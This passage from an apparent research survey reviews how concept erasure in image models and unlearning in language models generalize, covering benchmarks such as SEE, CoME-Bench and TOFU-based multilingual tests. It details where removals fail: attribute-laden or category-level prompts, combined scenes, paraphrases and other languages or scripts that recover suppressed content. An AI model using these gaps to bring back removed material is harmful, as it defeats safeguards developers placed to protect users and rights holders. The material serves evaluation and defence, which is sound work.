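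In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) tried to get around this by controlling the building blocks of each question. A model has to turn questions about DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, into queries. One question asks for the person who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also a parent of Malia Obama. The training examples might include "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" and "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?", which together contain everything needed for the longer query. Training examples can contain up to 75% of the links in a full question in the easy set, 50% in the medium set and 25% in the hard set, though the limit is never below two links.

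Schmidt and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), Qwen2.5-Coder and OLMo 2 (7 billion each), and GPT-4o-mini. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing results. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored highest, with 0.45 on the easy set, 0.26 on the medium set and 0.09 on the hard set. It scored at least 0.92 on its training examples in all three sets, so it had learned the smaller questions. Without fine-tuning, no model scored above 0.09 on any set, even with examples in the prompt.

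Some of these failures may have little to do with combining parts. Models given only examples in the prompt often failed on questions with a single link, perhaps because they did not know DBpedia's vocabulary. Schmidt and colleagues therefore ran another version with all the necessary pieces in the prompt. The best scores were then 0.57 on the easy set and 0.51 on the hard one. The gap between the sets nearly disappeared, which suggests that much of the earlier drop came from difficulty recalling or selecting the right pieces. But the models still often failed to combine the pieces they were given.

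Xu and colleagues held out no combinations. They gave 11 models all 16 examples of a simple code, in which each of four letters controls four squares of a 4 × 4 grid, and asked for a program that reproduces the grids. A program scores 100 if it handles each letter separately and 0 if it does no better than listing every example. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four scattered squares. Its programs still produced almost every grid correctly in the second case, so correct answers on every combination don't prove that a model has separated the parts.

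Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. Newer models are much more capable, so these scores do not show the limits of current models.

### When image models learn to combine

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studies diffusion models using only eight kinds of image. Each image shows a circle or triangle that is red or blue and large or small. The model receives three digits, one for each property, instead of a written prompt, so a misunderstood word cannot cause a failure. Okawa and colleagues arrange the eight kinds as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in only one property. They call this a concept graph.

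In one experiment, a model was trained on large red circles and the three kinds of image that differ from them in only one attribute: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Of the four combinations left out, three differed from the nearest training images in one attribute, such as large blue triangles, and the small blue triangle differed in two. The model learned the images in its training data first. It began to get the three nearer combinations right at around the 20th pass through the data, and the small blue triangle at around the 40th.

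The delay occurs because drawing a small blue triangle requires three skills at once. The model learned shapes and sizes early, but for a long time it drew nearly everything in red, the most common color in its training data. Okawa and colleagues score an image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, color and size are right. If the model gets shape and size right 99% of the time but color only 10%, its score is about 10%. Averaging the three would give 69% and hide the failure. Once the model learns the last skill, the product rises quickly, so the ability to combine seems to appear suddenly.

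They also give a simple formula for this. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each skill at each step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all *n* skills after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, the probability of having learned one particular skill is 65% after 10 steps, but the probability of having learned three particular skills is 28%. After 30 steps, the probabilities are 96% and 88%.

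But a model can learn every part and still fail to combine them. In another experiment, the only small shapes in the training data were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Okawa and colleagues tried to correct this by fine-tuning, but adding large blue triangles did not help, and adding small circles made the model forget combinations it had already learned.

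A test on photographs of faces used gender, smiling and hair color as the properties. New combinations again tended to appear later, but the order held only partly. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained diffusion models on part of a grid of visual properties and tested them on the rest. For a fixed number of images, adding new combinations helped more than adding images of the same ones. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found the same for image classifiers in 2025, so evidence from generation, classification and language tasks now supports the benefit of variety.

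### From learning to suppression

These experiments measure how models gain abilities, whereas a removal has to take an ability away or block it. The difference matters most when generalization fails. A SCAN network that has not learned to combine "jump" with "twice" produces the wrong actions. If a refusal does not carry over to a new combination, the model does what it could do before the removal and gives the user the forbidden content. Better compositional generalization can also make a removal harder, because the model can express the forbidden concept in more ways.

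A model also usually learns a concept from far more examples than the removal uses. It might have been trained on millions of sentences and pictures of cars, in every color and setting, while a developer may train the removal on only a few dozen requests, as Vasisht and colleagues did. The model may therefore combine "car" freely with other ideas in ways the suppression does not cover. Similarly, a model can learn a fact in many languages, while unlearning suppresses it in only some of them.

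Okawa and colleagues' results could also mean that removing a concept blocks new combinations that include it. If drawing a small red car takes three skills, each 95% reliable, the model succeeds about 86% of the time. A removal that cut the car skill to 5% would lower the success rate to less than 5%, both for this combination and for every other one that depends on that skill. But this works only if the removal damages the skill itself. If it only redirects familiar prompts, the model can still draw the car when a new prompt avoids the redirection.

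The results apply more directly to data filtering, because filtering prevents the model from learning a concept rather than removing it later. Okawa and colleagues suggest that filtering need not be perfect, because a model may not learn a concept that appears too rarely. But in their experiments, about 10 images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change color, while shape required more. A developer would need to know the threshold for a particular concept before relying on imperfect filtering.

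The findings on variety are a reason to train removals on many different combinations, but they don't establish that this will work. Moisio and colleagues showed that varied examples help a model use a phrase in a new position, but withholding a phrase is a different task. To test whether variety helps with that too, developers would need to leave some combinations out of the safeguard's training examples and check whether it still blocks them.

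## Image models asked for erased concepts in new combinations

Developers usually erase a concept from an image model by supplying little more than its name. Users can then ask for the concept with added colors or materials, or alongside other things, so these models are a direct test of whether a removal covers combinations that weren't used in the erasure.

### How erasure changes an image model

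A diffusion model encodes the prompt as a set of vectors, roughly one per word. At each step, it predicts which part of the current image is noise. The prompt influences these predictions through cross-attention layers, which compute a "key" and a "value" from each word's vector. These layers compare every region of the unfinished image with the keys and pass on the values of the words that match best. Other layers, such as self-attention, relate regions of the image to each other without using the prompt.

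Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which fine-tunes one copy of the model while a second copy stays unchanged. To erase "car", each training step works as follows:

1. The edited copy starts drawing from the prompt "car" and stops partway, leaving a half-finished image.
2. The unchanged copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt "car" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the word's contribution.
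3. Training moves the edited copy's prediction for "car" toward the prediction with no prompt, minus η times the word's contribution.

If η were 0, the edited copy would learn to treat "car" like an empty prompt. A positive η steers the image away from cars. In a test on nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

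All 1,000 training steps use the same prompt. The erasure affects "red car" or "automobile" only because those prompts pass through some of the same weights, so its reach depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, and the other, ESD-u, changes only the remaining layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both pictures. They therefore recommend ESD-x for erasing a named artist's style and ESD-u for erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

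UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, involves no training. It edits the matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values. The developer chooses a replacement for the target, such as "art" for an artist's name, and can list concepts to preserve. If *W*₀ is the original matrix, *t* the target's vector, *r* the replacement's and *k* that of a preserved concept, the new matrix *W* minimizes

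‖*Wt* − *W*₀*r*‖² + Σ ‖*Wk* − *W*₀*k*‖²

where the sum runs over all preserved concepts. A formula gives the solution directly, and the edit takes less than a minute. Rearranging that formula shows what happens to any other vector *u*:

*Wu* = *W*₀*u* + *s*(*u*) × *W*₀(*r* − *t*)

Every phrase gets the same push away from the target and toward the replacement, multiplied by a number *s*(*u*). This number depends on how the phrase's vector overlaps with the vectors of the target and the preserved concepts. The multipliers below are from an invented example with two-dimensional vectors.

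| Phrase | Vector | Share of the edit, nothing preserved | Share of the edit, "bus" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| car (target) | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| red car | (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 35% |
| bus | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |

The third column assumes a very small penalty on any change to the matrix. Without a preserve list, the edit also affects buses. Protecting "bus" prevents that but more than halves the effect on "red car", because the two vectors overlap. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which makes them easier to separate, but the developer still specifies the outcome only for the listed phrases.

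UCE works very well when a prompt uses the target's exact name. Across ten object classes, a classifier recognized the requested object in 78.2% of images before erasure, 12.6% after ESD-u and 2.6% after UCE. UCE also left the other nine classes intact, whereas ESD-u lowered their accuracy from 78.2% to 63.2%. But when Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" and tested the models on 4,703 prompts, many of which do not name it, ESD-u reduced nude images by 64% and UCE by only 49%. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) also found that training the layers outside cross-attention removed nudity much better than training cross-attention alone.

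Later work criticizes ESD and UCE for depending on words. In examples from *Receler* (2023), models edited with either method still drew the target when the prompt paraphrased it. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) argues that text alone doesn't describe a visual concept well enough, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that methods like ESD still depend on the prompts used for erasure. Both papers propose using images as well as text to define the target.

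### Adding attributes to the erased object

The SEE benchmark from Saha and colleagues tests this systematically with 5,056 prompts, 64 for each of 79 everyday objects. The prompts for a car, for example, range from "car" to "small red wooden car". Saha and colleagues tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating four images per prompt, or 20,224 for each model. Besides ESD and UCE, they tested two more methods that calculate an edit directly (RECE and MACE), one that adds very small trained modules (SPM), and one that trains against adversarial prompts (AdvUnlearn).

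Four other models judged the images. One was CLIP, which matches images with text labels, and the other three answered questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Their averages were usually within two or three points of each other. The table gives CLIP's results. Dai and colleagues calculated the averages for erased categories.

| Method | Erased object still appears | Other objects still appear | Erased category still appears through its descendants | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
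|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 92% | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 84% | 52% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% | 83% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% | 81% | 59% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% | 83% | 61% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 84% | 61% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% | 83% | 60% |

Across all four judges, the erased object appeared in 23% to 35% of images, compared with about 92% before erasure, so the removals carried over to most combinations they had not been given. But the object came back more often as prompts moved further from the erased word, whether Saha and colleagues measured distance by the number of added attributes or by the similarity of the encoded text. For example, all six methods stopped the model from drawing a bird when the prompt was "a bird", but not when it was "a red bird".

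Results also varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. Cars were among the hardest to erase, appearing in 95% of the unedited model's images and still in 35% after UCE, 61% after MACE, 68% after RECE and 81% after SPM. Forks, beds and toasters were the easiest, but the unedited model drew them in only about 38% of images, so erasure explains only part of their absence from the edited models' images.

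Spillover was highest for concepts close to the target, as the formula for UCE would suggest. After four of the methods erased "cup", cups appeared in about 10% of images or fewer, but wine glasses also fell from 91% to 41–48%. With every method, erasing "blue couch" also stopped the model from drawing a blue chair. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that edit the encoded prompt or steer generation, which can be too coarse to separate a target from concepts with a similar visual structure.

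Methods with better coverage did not always have more spillover. SPM scored worst on both measures. RECE had the best coverage and lost fewer harmless objects than four of the other five methods. UCE lost the fewest, about 27% of those the original model could draw.

### Erasing a category by its name

Coverage was far worse when Saha and colleagues erased a whole category, such as "vehicle", and then asked for its members, with and without attributes. In seven of the eleven categories (vehicles, outdoor objects, animals, sports equipment, food, furniture and appliances), the members still appeared in more than 80% of images under every method. For vehicles, the rate was 96% before erasure and 92% to 95% after. In the other four categories (accessories, electronics, kitchen items and indoor objects), the rate after erasure ranged from 57% to 82%. All six methods could erase "food" by name,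 but they still produced a pizza when asked for "a large pizza".

Loosely defined SEE categories can't explain the results. A developer might reasonably object that they never asked to remove bicycles, and some category names describe their contents poorly. For example, "furniture" includes potted plants and toilets, and "indoor" includes scissors and teddy bears. A method that still drew scissors after a developer erased "indoor" would be behaving sensibly. But "indoor" had some of the lowest evasion rates, while erasure barely affected "animal" and "vehicle", which include clear cases such as dogs and cars.

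Whether erasing "vehicle" should also erase "bicycle" depends on the developer's goal. Stopping a model from drawing vehicles requires erasing bicycles too, and a copyright holder may want a whole brand removed. *DyME* (2025) includes a benchmark for such requests, in which brands contain series and series contain characters. A developer could also list every member of a category and erase them all, but coverage would then depend on the list rather than on what the model has learned about the category.

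Saha and colleagues tried a version of this for single objects by erasing all 63 attribute variants of "couch" and "teddy bear" along with the plain names. When they erased all variants at once, the edited models still drew couches and bears. Because the erasure had included every tested prompt, a lack of generalization cannot explain these failures. Erasing the variants one after another worked better. None of the edited models then drew a teddy bear, though those edited with RECE and MACE still drew things resembling couches.

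That comparison measured only whether the target disappeared. Dozens of successive edits might also do more harm to other content. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD damaged a model more when they erased artists one after another, with 1,000 training steps each, than when they erased them together in a single run of 1,000 steps.

### When the object disappears but its color stays

Erasing an object can also move its attributes to another object in the image. SEE tests this with prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the erased one, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant" when the couch has been erased. If the plant turns blue, that counts as attribute leakage. Leakage occurred in about 35% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 52% to 62% after erasure.

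Maps of the model's cross-attention suggest how this happens. In one example, the erasure removed a bench, and attention for "wooden" moved from the bench's location to a bird, which came out wooden. In another, attention for "large" shifted to a donut even though the couch remained, so leakage can occur even when erasure fails. Saha and colleagues also found that attention for the target's name spread over irrelevant parts of the image when erasure failed and stayed concentrated when it succeeded. This correlation across methods does not establish that scattered attention causes the failures.

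### How far the SEE results carry over

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, and the similar results for versions 1.5 and 2.1 come from the same family. Some erasure methods do not apply to newer designs. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE depends on features specific to diffusion and cannot be used on autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece. Erasing everyday objects may also work differently from erasing nudity, violence or a particular person's face, which developers are more likely to want to remove.

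The automated judges can also make mistakes. In the category test, CLIP gives each image one of the category labels, so it could label a picture of an empty road "vehicle". Such mistakes probably don't explain the main result, because the models that answered yes-or-no questions gave similar rates, but several judges can make the same errors.

### Looking up the descendants

The methods that did so badly on categories all change the model's weights. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and edits each encoded prompt. It uses vector similarity to estimate whether the prompt contains the target concept and, if so, subtracts the target's direction. This works poorly when a narrower concept is not similar enough to the target's name, as with the poodle that the model could still draw after "mammal" was erased.

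Dai and colleagues extended this method with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and called the result Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery (HGSS). HGSS first checks whether each term in a prompt matches the target's name. If a term doesn't match, HGSS searches WordNet for a chain linking it to the target. For example, WordNet lists a poodle as a kind of dog and a dog as a kind of mammal, so if the target is "mammal", HGSS adds "poodle" to the terms it subtracts. For terms outside WordNet, such as brand names, HGSS uses similarity instead.

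HGSS uses two rules to keep its search from matching unrelated concepts. It ignores very general terms such as "object", which would otherwise link cars to apples, and it checks compound nouns as a whole, so erasing "mammal" does not remove a baseball bat. A separate step during the first 60% of image generation keeps attributes attached to the right nouns.

On SEE's category test, HGSS reduced the average rate at which erased categories still appeared from 29.54% with plain Semantic Surgery to 10.02%. Almost all of the reduction came from the search for descendants. Adding only that search lowered the rate to 12.19%, while adding only the attribute step left it at 29.40%. The search alone also increased spillover, lowering the score for harmless neighbors from 31.22 to 21.39, but adding the attribute step raised that score to 30.04. Attribute leakage fell from 82% with Semantic Surgery to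 38% with HGSS, close to the unedited model's 35%.

Dai and colleagues built their set of harmless prompts differently from Saha and colleagues, so we cannot tell from those neighbor scores whether HGSS causes more or less spillover than editing the weights. On another benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, HGSS caused some additional spillover compared with Semantic Surgery. Removal of target objects rose from 90% to 94%, but two measures of what the model should retain fell, one from 98% to 95% and the other from 99% to 96%.

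HGSS generalizes from the developer's point of view, because naming "mammal" also covers poodles without an example of one. But the model itself has learned nothing about which concepts belong together, since an external list supplies the fact that a poodle is a mammal. The results by category are consistent with this. The rate for animals, which WordNet classifies in detail, fell from 34% to under 2%, but the rate for indoor objects fell only from 31% to 25%. Dai and colleagues attribute the weaker results for indoor and kitchen items to the many compound nouns in those categories and to the cautious rule HGSS uses for such nouns.

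An external list is still a useful safeguard, and a developer can inspect and extend it. Its coverage is likely to be weaker for recent slang, descriptions that avoid naming the object, and languages missing from the dictionary. It also works only when the system's operator controls the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues erased concepts from the weights because a user who has downloaded the model can skip the prompt editing.

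### Several erased concepts in one scene

A model may suppress Mario and polar bears separately but not when a prompt asks for both. This was difficult to test on early image models, which often could not draw several requested characters together. Ko and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a newer model that uses a related process called flow matching. Their benchmark, CoME-Bench, has about 28,000 prompts that combine two or three erased concepts, chosen from ten cartoon characters and ten objects. They kept a prompt only if the unedited model drew every concept in all three trial images, so if an edited model leaves out a concept, the reason is unlikely to be that the original model couldn't draw it.

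Earlier methods had low erasure success rates. For prompts that combined two characters, the rate was 29% for MACE and 4% for EraseAnything, which was designed for models like FLUX. For prompts that combined one character and one object, the rates were 21% and 3%, respectively. The MACE figures may understate its ability, because Ko and colleagues had to adapt it to a type of model it was not designed for.

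Their own method, Mosaic, first trains a separate eraser for each concept. They noticed that an eraser for Mario changes the model's predictions mainly in the part of the image where Mario would appear. At each early step, Mosaic therefore compares each eraser's predictions with the original model's and applies that eraser only in the region where the two differ most. *Receler* had earlier combined erasers by averaging their outputs over the whole image, which weakens each one wherever the others make no change.

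Mosaic raised the success rate to 55% for two characters and 34% for a character with an object, using about two and a half times the computation of ordinary generation. That is a clear improvement, but Mosaic still often fails on prompts that simply put erased concepts side by side. The tests include no unfamiliar targets, since Mosaic has an eraser for every concept in the scene.

### Erasing only the combination

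UCE is poorly suited to forbidding only a combination, such as children drinking wine. Its formula implies that redirecting "child drinking wine" also shifts "child" and "wine", to the extent that their vectors overlap with the full phrase's vector, unless the developer preserves them separately.

Nie and colleagues designed a method called CoGFD for such cases. It uses a language model to build a graph of concepts and the combinations that lead to the same theme. It then fine-tunes the image model to separate the high-level features that occur together in those combinations, while limiting the effect on each individual concept. They report that CoGFD outperformed earlier methods across a range of combinations.

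CoGFD acts on the interaction between concepts, which an additive model would leave out. But like HGSS, it relies on outside knowledge to decide which forms belong to the target. If the language model's graph includes wine and beer but not cider, the erasure has to generalize from wine and beer to cover cider. Testing this would require holding out whole combinations from the graph, since the method could succeed on the listed ones without generalizing.

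### Damage to harmless combinations

Erasing a concept can weaken a model's ability to combine things, even in scenes unrelated to that concept. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that existing techniques fell short in preserving image quality. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) focused on combinations. They used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the edited models on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

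On average, scores fell by 29% for giving objects the right color, 41% for placing them correctly in two dimensions, and 23% for drawing the right number of them. A few very destructive methods account for much of this. One of them, EraseDiff, cut the color score by 97% and left the model almost unable to draw even a single requested object. The median loss across all the results was about 15% for color and 5% for counting, but 31% for placement, so placement got worse under most methods. The original model was already poor at placement, scoring 0.117 out of 1.

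Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between thorough erasure and the ability to combine concepts, but their results contain exceptions. In the table below, erasure is the share of 200 nudity-related test prompts on which each method worked, and the last column gives the change in the average score across eight kinds of combination.

| Method | Erasure | Change in combination score |
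|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59% | +0.4% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% |
| ESD | 93% | −10.5% |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% |

ACE, another fine-tuning method, erased nudity almost completely on these prompts with no average loss, so the damage is avoidable. UCE also did well, although on a second benchmark it drew two requested objects together 24% less often than the original model. SPM did little harm here but failed to erase nudity on two in five prompts, and on SEE, where the targets were everyday objects, it caused the most spillover of the six methods. A method's results on one target are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

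## Unlearned facts asked for in other wordings and languages

"Where was she born?" and "¿Dónde nació?" have the same answer, so removing the fact itself from a language model would cover both questions. Researchers often test this with TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere.

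### Three unlearning methods

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. Gradient difference lowers the loss on the retain set but raises it on the forget set, by minimizing

total = *a* × (retain loss) − *b* × (forget loss)

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two. Suppose *a* is 5, *b* is 1, and the model gives correct answers a probability of 0.9 on both sets. With the usual loss, −ln *p*, the total is 5 × 0.105 − 0.105 = 0.42. Cutting the probability of the forget-set answers to 0.1 lowers the total to −1.78, and cutting it to 0.01 lowers it to −4.08. The total has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing these answers down long after the model has stopped giving them.

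SimNPO (simple negative preference optimization) also makes the forget-set answers less probable, but its updates shrink as those answers become unlikely. It averages over each answer's length so that long answers don't dominate, and it adds ordinary training on the retain set.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains a model to produce a fixed random vector at one chosen layer when it processes text from the forget set, and to keep its original vectors at that layer for text from the retain set. The later layers then receive little information that could be used to answer questions about the forgotten material.

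### Measuring what is left

Skow and colleagues tested all three methods in the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, a benchmark published in September 2026 that covers 174 pairings of language and script and 25 paraphrase types, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. They fine-tuned three small multilingual models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2) on TOFU in 27 languages, one language at a time. Each model then unlearned a tenth of the facts in the language it had learned them in. Across the three methods, this produced 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from versions of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages at once, for a total of 287.

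For each fine-tuned model, they also trained a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Its probability of giving a correct answer is not zero, because it can guess, for example, that an author born in Baku has an Azerbaijani name. Residual access takes this into account:

*R* = (after − never) / (before − never)

Here "before" and "after" are the average probabilities that the model gives the correct answers before and after unlearning, and "never" is the same average for the comparison model. If they are 0.85, 0.25 and 0.10, *R* is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, so unlearning has removed 80% of the access. If "after" were 0.05, the share removed would be 107%, because the model would be less likely to give the right answer than one that never learned it.

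Comparing methods also means little unless they cause the same amount of forgetting in the training language. Otherwise, a method could seem thorough because the model produces gibberish, or gentle because the model has hardly forgotten anything. Skow and colleagues therefore saved models at short intervals during unlearning and used the first one with at least 95% of the access removed on average across the languages used for unlearning, and at least 90% removed in each.

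### One language unlearned, the others tested

| Method | Removed in the training language | Removed when only the question is translated | Removed when question and answer are translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

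All three methods removed nearly everything in the training language, but only gradient difference reached 90% in most of the others. It averaged 111%, which means it typically suppressed answers below the level of the comparison model, as we might expect from a loss with no lower limit. By the usual definition, an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the facts, so this is too much suppression. Strong suppression in some languages also offsets weak suppression in others when the results are averaged.

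The models had learned much less in the other languages, so unlearning had less to remove. Fine-tuning raised the probability of a correct answer by 0.82 on average in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. In nearly half of the other languages, the models had not learned enough for a meaningful test. If a large percentage of the gain remains after unlearning, the remaining probability may therefore still be small, but a user who wants the fact can choose the language where the most remains.

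The worst language was usually one with little training data, but with RMU it was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in 10.

Other studies also found that unlearning transfers only partly. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) describes the effects of unlearning as mostly specific to one language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) found, for every language it used as a starting point, facts that the model no longer gave in that language but still gave in languages left out of the unlearning.

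A developer may not know which language a model learned a fact in. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* tested whether unlearning a fact in one language removes it when the model learned it in another. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English cut its score on Turkish questions from 99 to 44 out of 100. For facts learned in German, the score fell from 90 to 49, but for Russian it fell only from 95 to 85, and for Chinese it did not change. Of these four languages, only Turkish and German share a script with English. Transfer also depended on direction, since unlearning in German cut the score for facts learned in English only from 93 to 76. Much of the suppressed knowledge was still in the model, because the researchers could restore it without retraining.

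### The same language in another script

Skow and colleagues' experiment with Hindi in two scripts is a cleaner test of whether unlearning acts on meaning or form, because only the script of the questions changed and the answers stayed in Hindi's own script. Unlearning with questions in Latin letters cut the probability of the correct answer to one question about an author's genre from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Hindi's own script.

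The averages across 16 training runs show the same pattern as that single question. When the training and test questions used the same script, the loss on the correct answer rose by 6 more with SimNPO, and by 8 more with RMU, than when the scripts differed. The loss is logarithmic, so a rise of 6 divides the probability of the correct answer by about 400.

Still, Skow and colleagues' results across languages suggest that their conclusion about form and meaning is too strong. If unlearning acted only on form, translating the question would have restored nearly all access to the unlearned facts. But SimNPO removed 82% of that access on average, even when both question and answer were in another language.

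Wording mattered within English as well. After unlearning, a model gave one author's name a probability of 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me", but 0.62 when it was a question with the birth date and birthplace in a different order. To compare types of paraphrase, Skow and colleagues counted how often a model gave the correct answer a higher probability with one type than with another for the same question. After SimNPO, paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "could" or "might", ranked first in all three model families and won 68% of comparisons, but they had won 78% before unlearning, so they were already easy for the models. Paraphrases that rearranged clauses, or turned a question into a statement or command, are better evidence of a gap in the unlearning, because their win rates rose from about 54% to between 58% and 59%.

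### Choosing which languages to train on

Unlearning the facts in every language is the obvious remedy, but it has a drawback. Skow and colleagues tried it on nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages, then had the models write out answers in all six.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully disclosed the fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% |
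| Best set of three, chosen with hindsight | 20% | 13% |
| All six | 14% | 17% |

Three well-chosen languages achieved most of the benefit, so they developed COVER, a method for choosing them in advance. COVER needs only harmless questions in each language and access to the model's internal vectors. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of languages, COVER measures how much closer a question's vector is to that of its translation than to that of the most similar unrelated question. A large margin suggests that the model represents the two languages in much the same way.
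2. For each language outside a proposed set, it takes the largest margin from any language in the set. If the margins to Nepali are 0.1 from English, 0.4 from Hindi and 0.2 from Arabic, Nepali counts as 0.4.
3. It scores the set on these values and picks the set with the highest score. The simplest version averages them, while the full version also considers how uneven they are, and learns from earlier unlearning runs how much weight to give each measure.

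On two new forget sets, COVER reduced residual access in the three languages left out by 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages. The largest reduction was for Tiny Aya, from 39% to 29%, and the smallest was for Llama, from 49% to 45%. For Llama, reusing the three languages that worked best on an earlier forget set would have reduced access to 37%. On real news articles with human translations, the reductions were at most 6.1%. COVER therefore makes better use of a limited translation budget, but it leaves a good deal of access in the other languages.

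The languages that work best individually don't necessarily work best together. In one group of six languages, English was the best single choice for all three models. But English, Spanish and Chinese together were the worst set of three for both Tiny Aya and Qwen3. The best set for both was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, even though Japanese was the worst single choice. As in the experiments on learning, examples seem to help most when they differ from one another.

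### When unlearning survives rewording

Some unlearning methods still work well when users reword a question in the same language. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) had a small Llama model unlearn 40 questions, or 1% of TOFU. A GPT model judged whether the Llama model's answers still matched the correct ones.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Reworded questions answered correctly |
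|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| BLUR | 36.0% | 49.0% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| SAUL | about 1% or less | 1.5% |

The model was already worse at reworded questions before unlearning, so the first row is the baseline for judging each method. BLUR, an earlier method, more than halved the number of correct answers to the original questions but had almost no effect on the reworded ones. PDU removed about 90% of correct answers to the original questions but only 27% of those to the reworded ones.

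SAUL raises the forget loss to a set threshold, checks that it stays there when the weights change slightly, and then concentrates on the retain set. These features probably don't explain why the facts stayed removed when questions were reworded, because a version without the threshold or the check answered only 0.5% of the reworded questions correctly. More likely, the removal held because Choi and colleagues tuned SAUL and its simpler versions until their answers had almost no words in common with the correct ones, while answers from BLUR and PDU still had considerably more. Even the answers of a model that never saw the facts would share some words with the correct ones by chance, so SAUL's removal may hold partly because it suppresses more than the definition of unlearning requires.

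In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2025) used a different measure, forget quality, which is high when a model's answers statistically resemble those of a model that never learned the facts. On reworded questions, SimNPO scored 0.39, gradient difference 0.35 and RMU 0.28, about the same as on ordinary TOFU questions in a separate experiment. When Asif and Amiri asked questions in a second language and requested answers in English, the scores fell to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.22, so translation lowered forget quality more than rewording did.

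RMU ranked last in both this study and the Tensor, but SimNPO and gradient difference swapped places. The different measures may explain the swap, since forget quality penalizes a model for falling below the comparison model and residual access does not.

Results also depend on how many rewordings a tester tries. *Cascade* (2026) uses 11 prompts for each fact, including indirect questions, partial clues and explicit requests to reconstruct the answer. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each fact by the paraphrase that recovers the most, which can show much more recovery than an average would. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of recovering a fact, a user who tries ten has about a 40% chance of recovering it. The original training data also matter, since *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that models unlearn facts more effectively if they first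 learned them from several paraphrases.

### Faces, names and yes-or-no questions

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images. They used 13 methods to make it unlearn the faces of three celebrities but keep seven others. They then asked it to name the person in a picture, asked the same question in other words, and asked whether the picture showed a particular person. In each cell below, the first number is the share of forget-set questions the model failed, and the second is the share of retain-set questions it got right.

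| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23% / 81% | 17% / 81% | 2% / 99% |
| SimNPO | 100% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 15% / 47% |
| SLUG | 96% / 21% | 75% / 49% | 11% / 95% |
| RAZOR | 94% / 40% | 93% / 41% | 7% / 95% |
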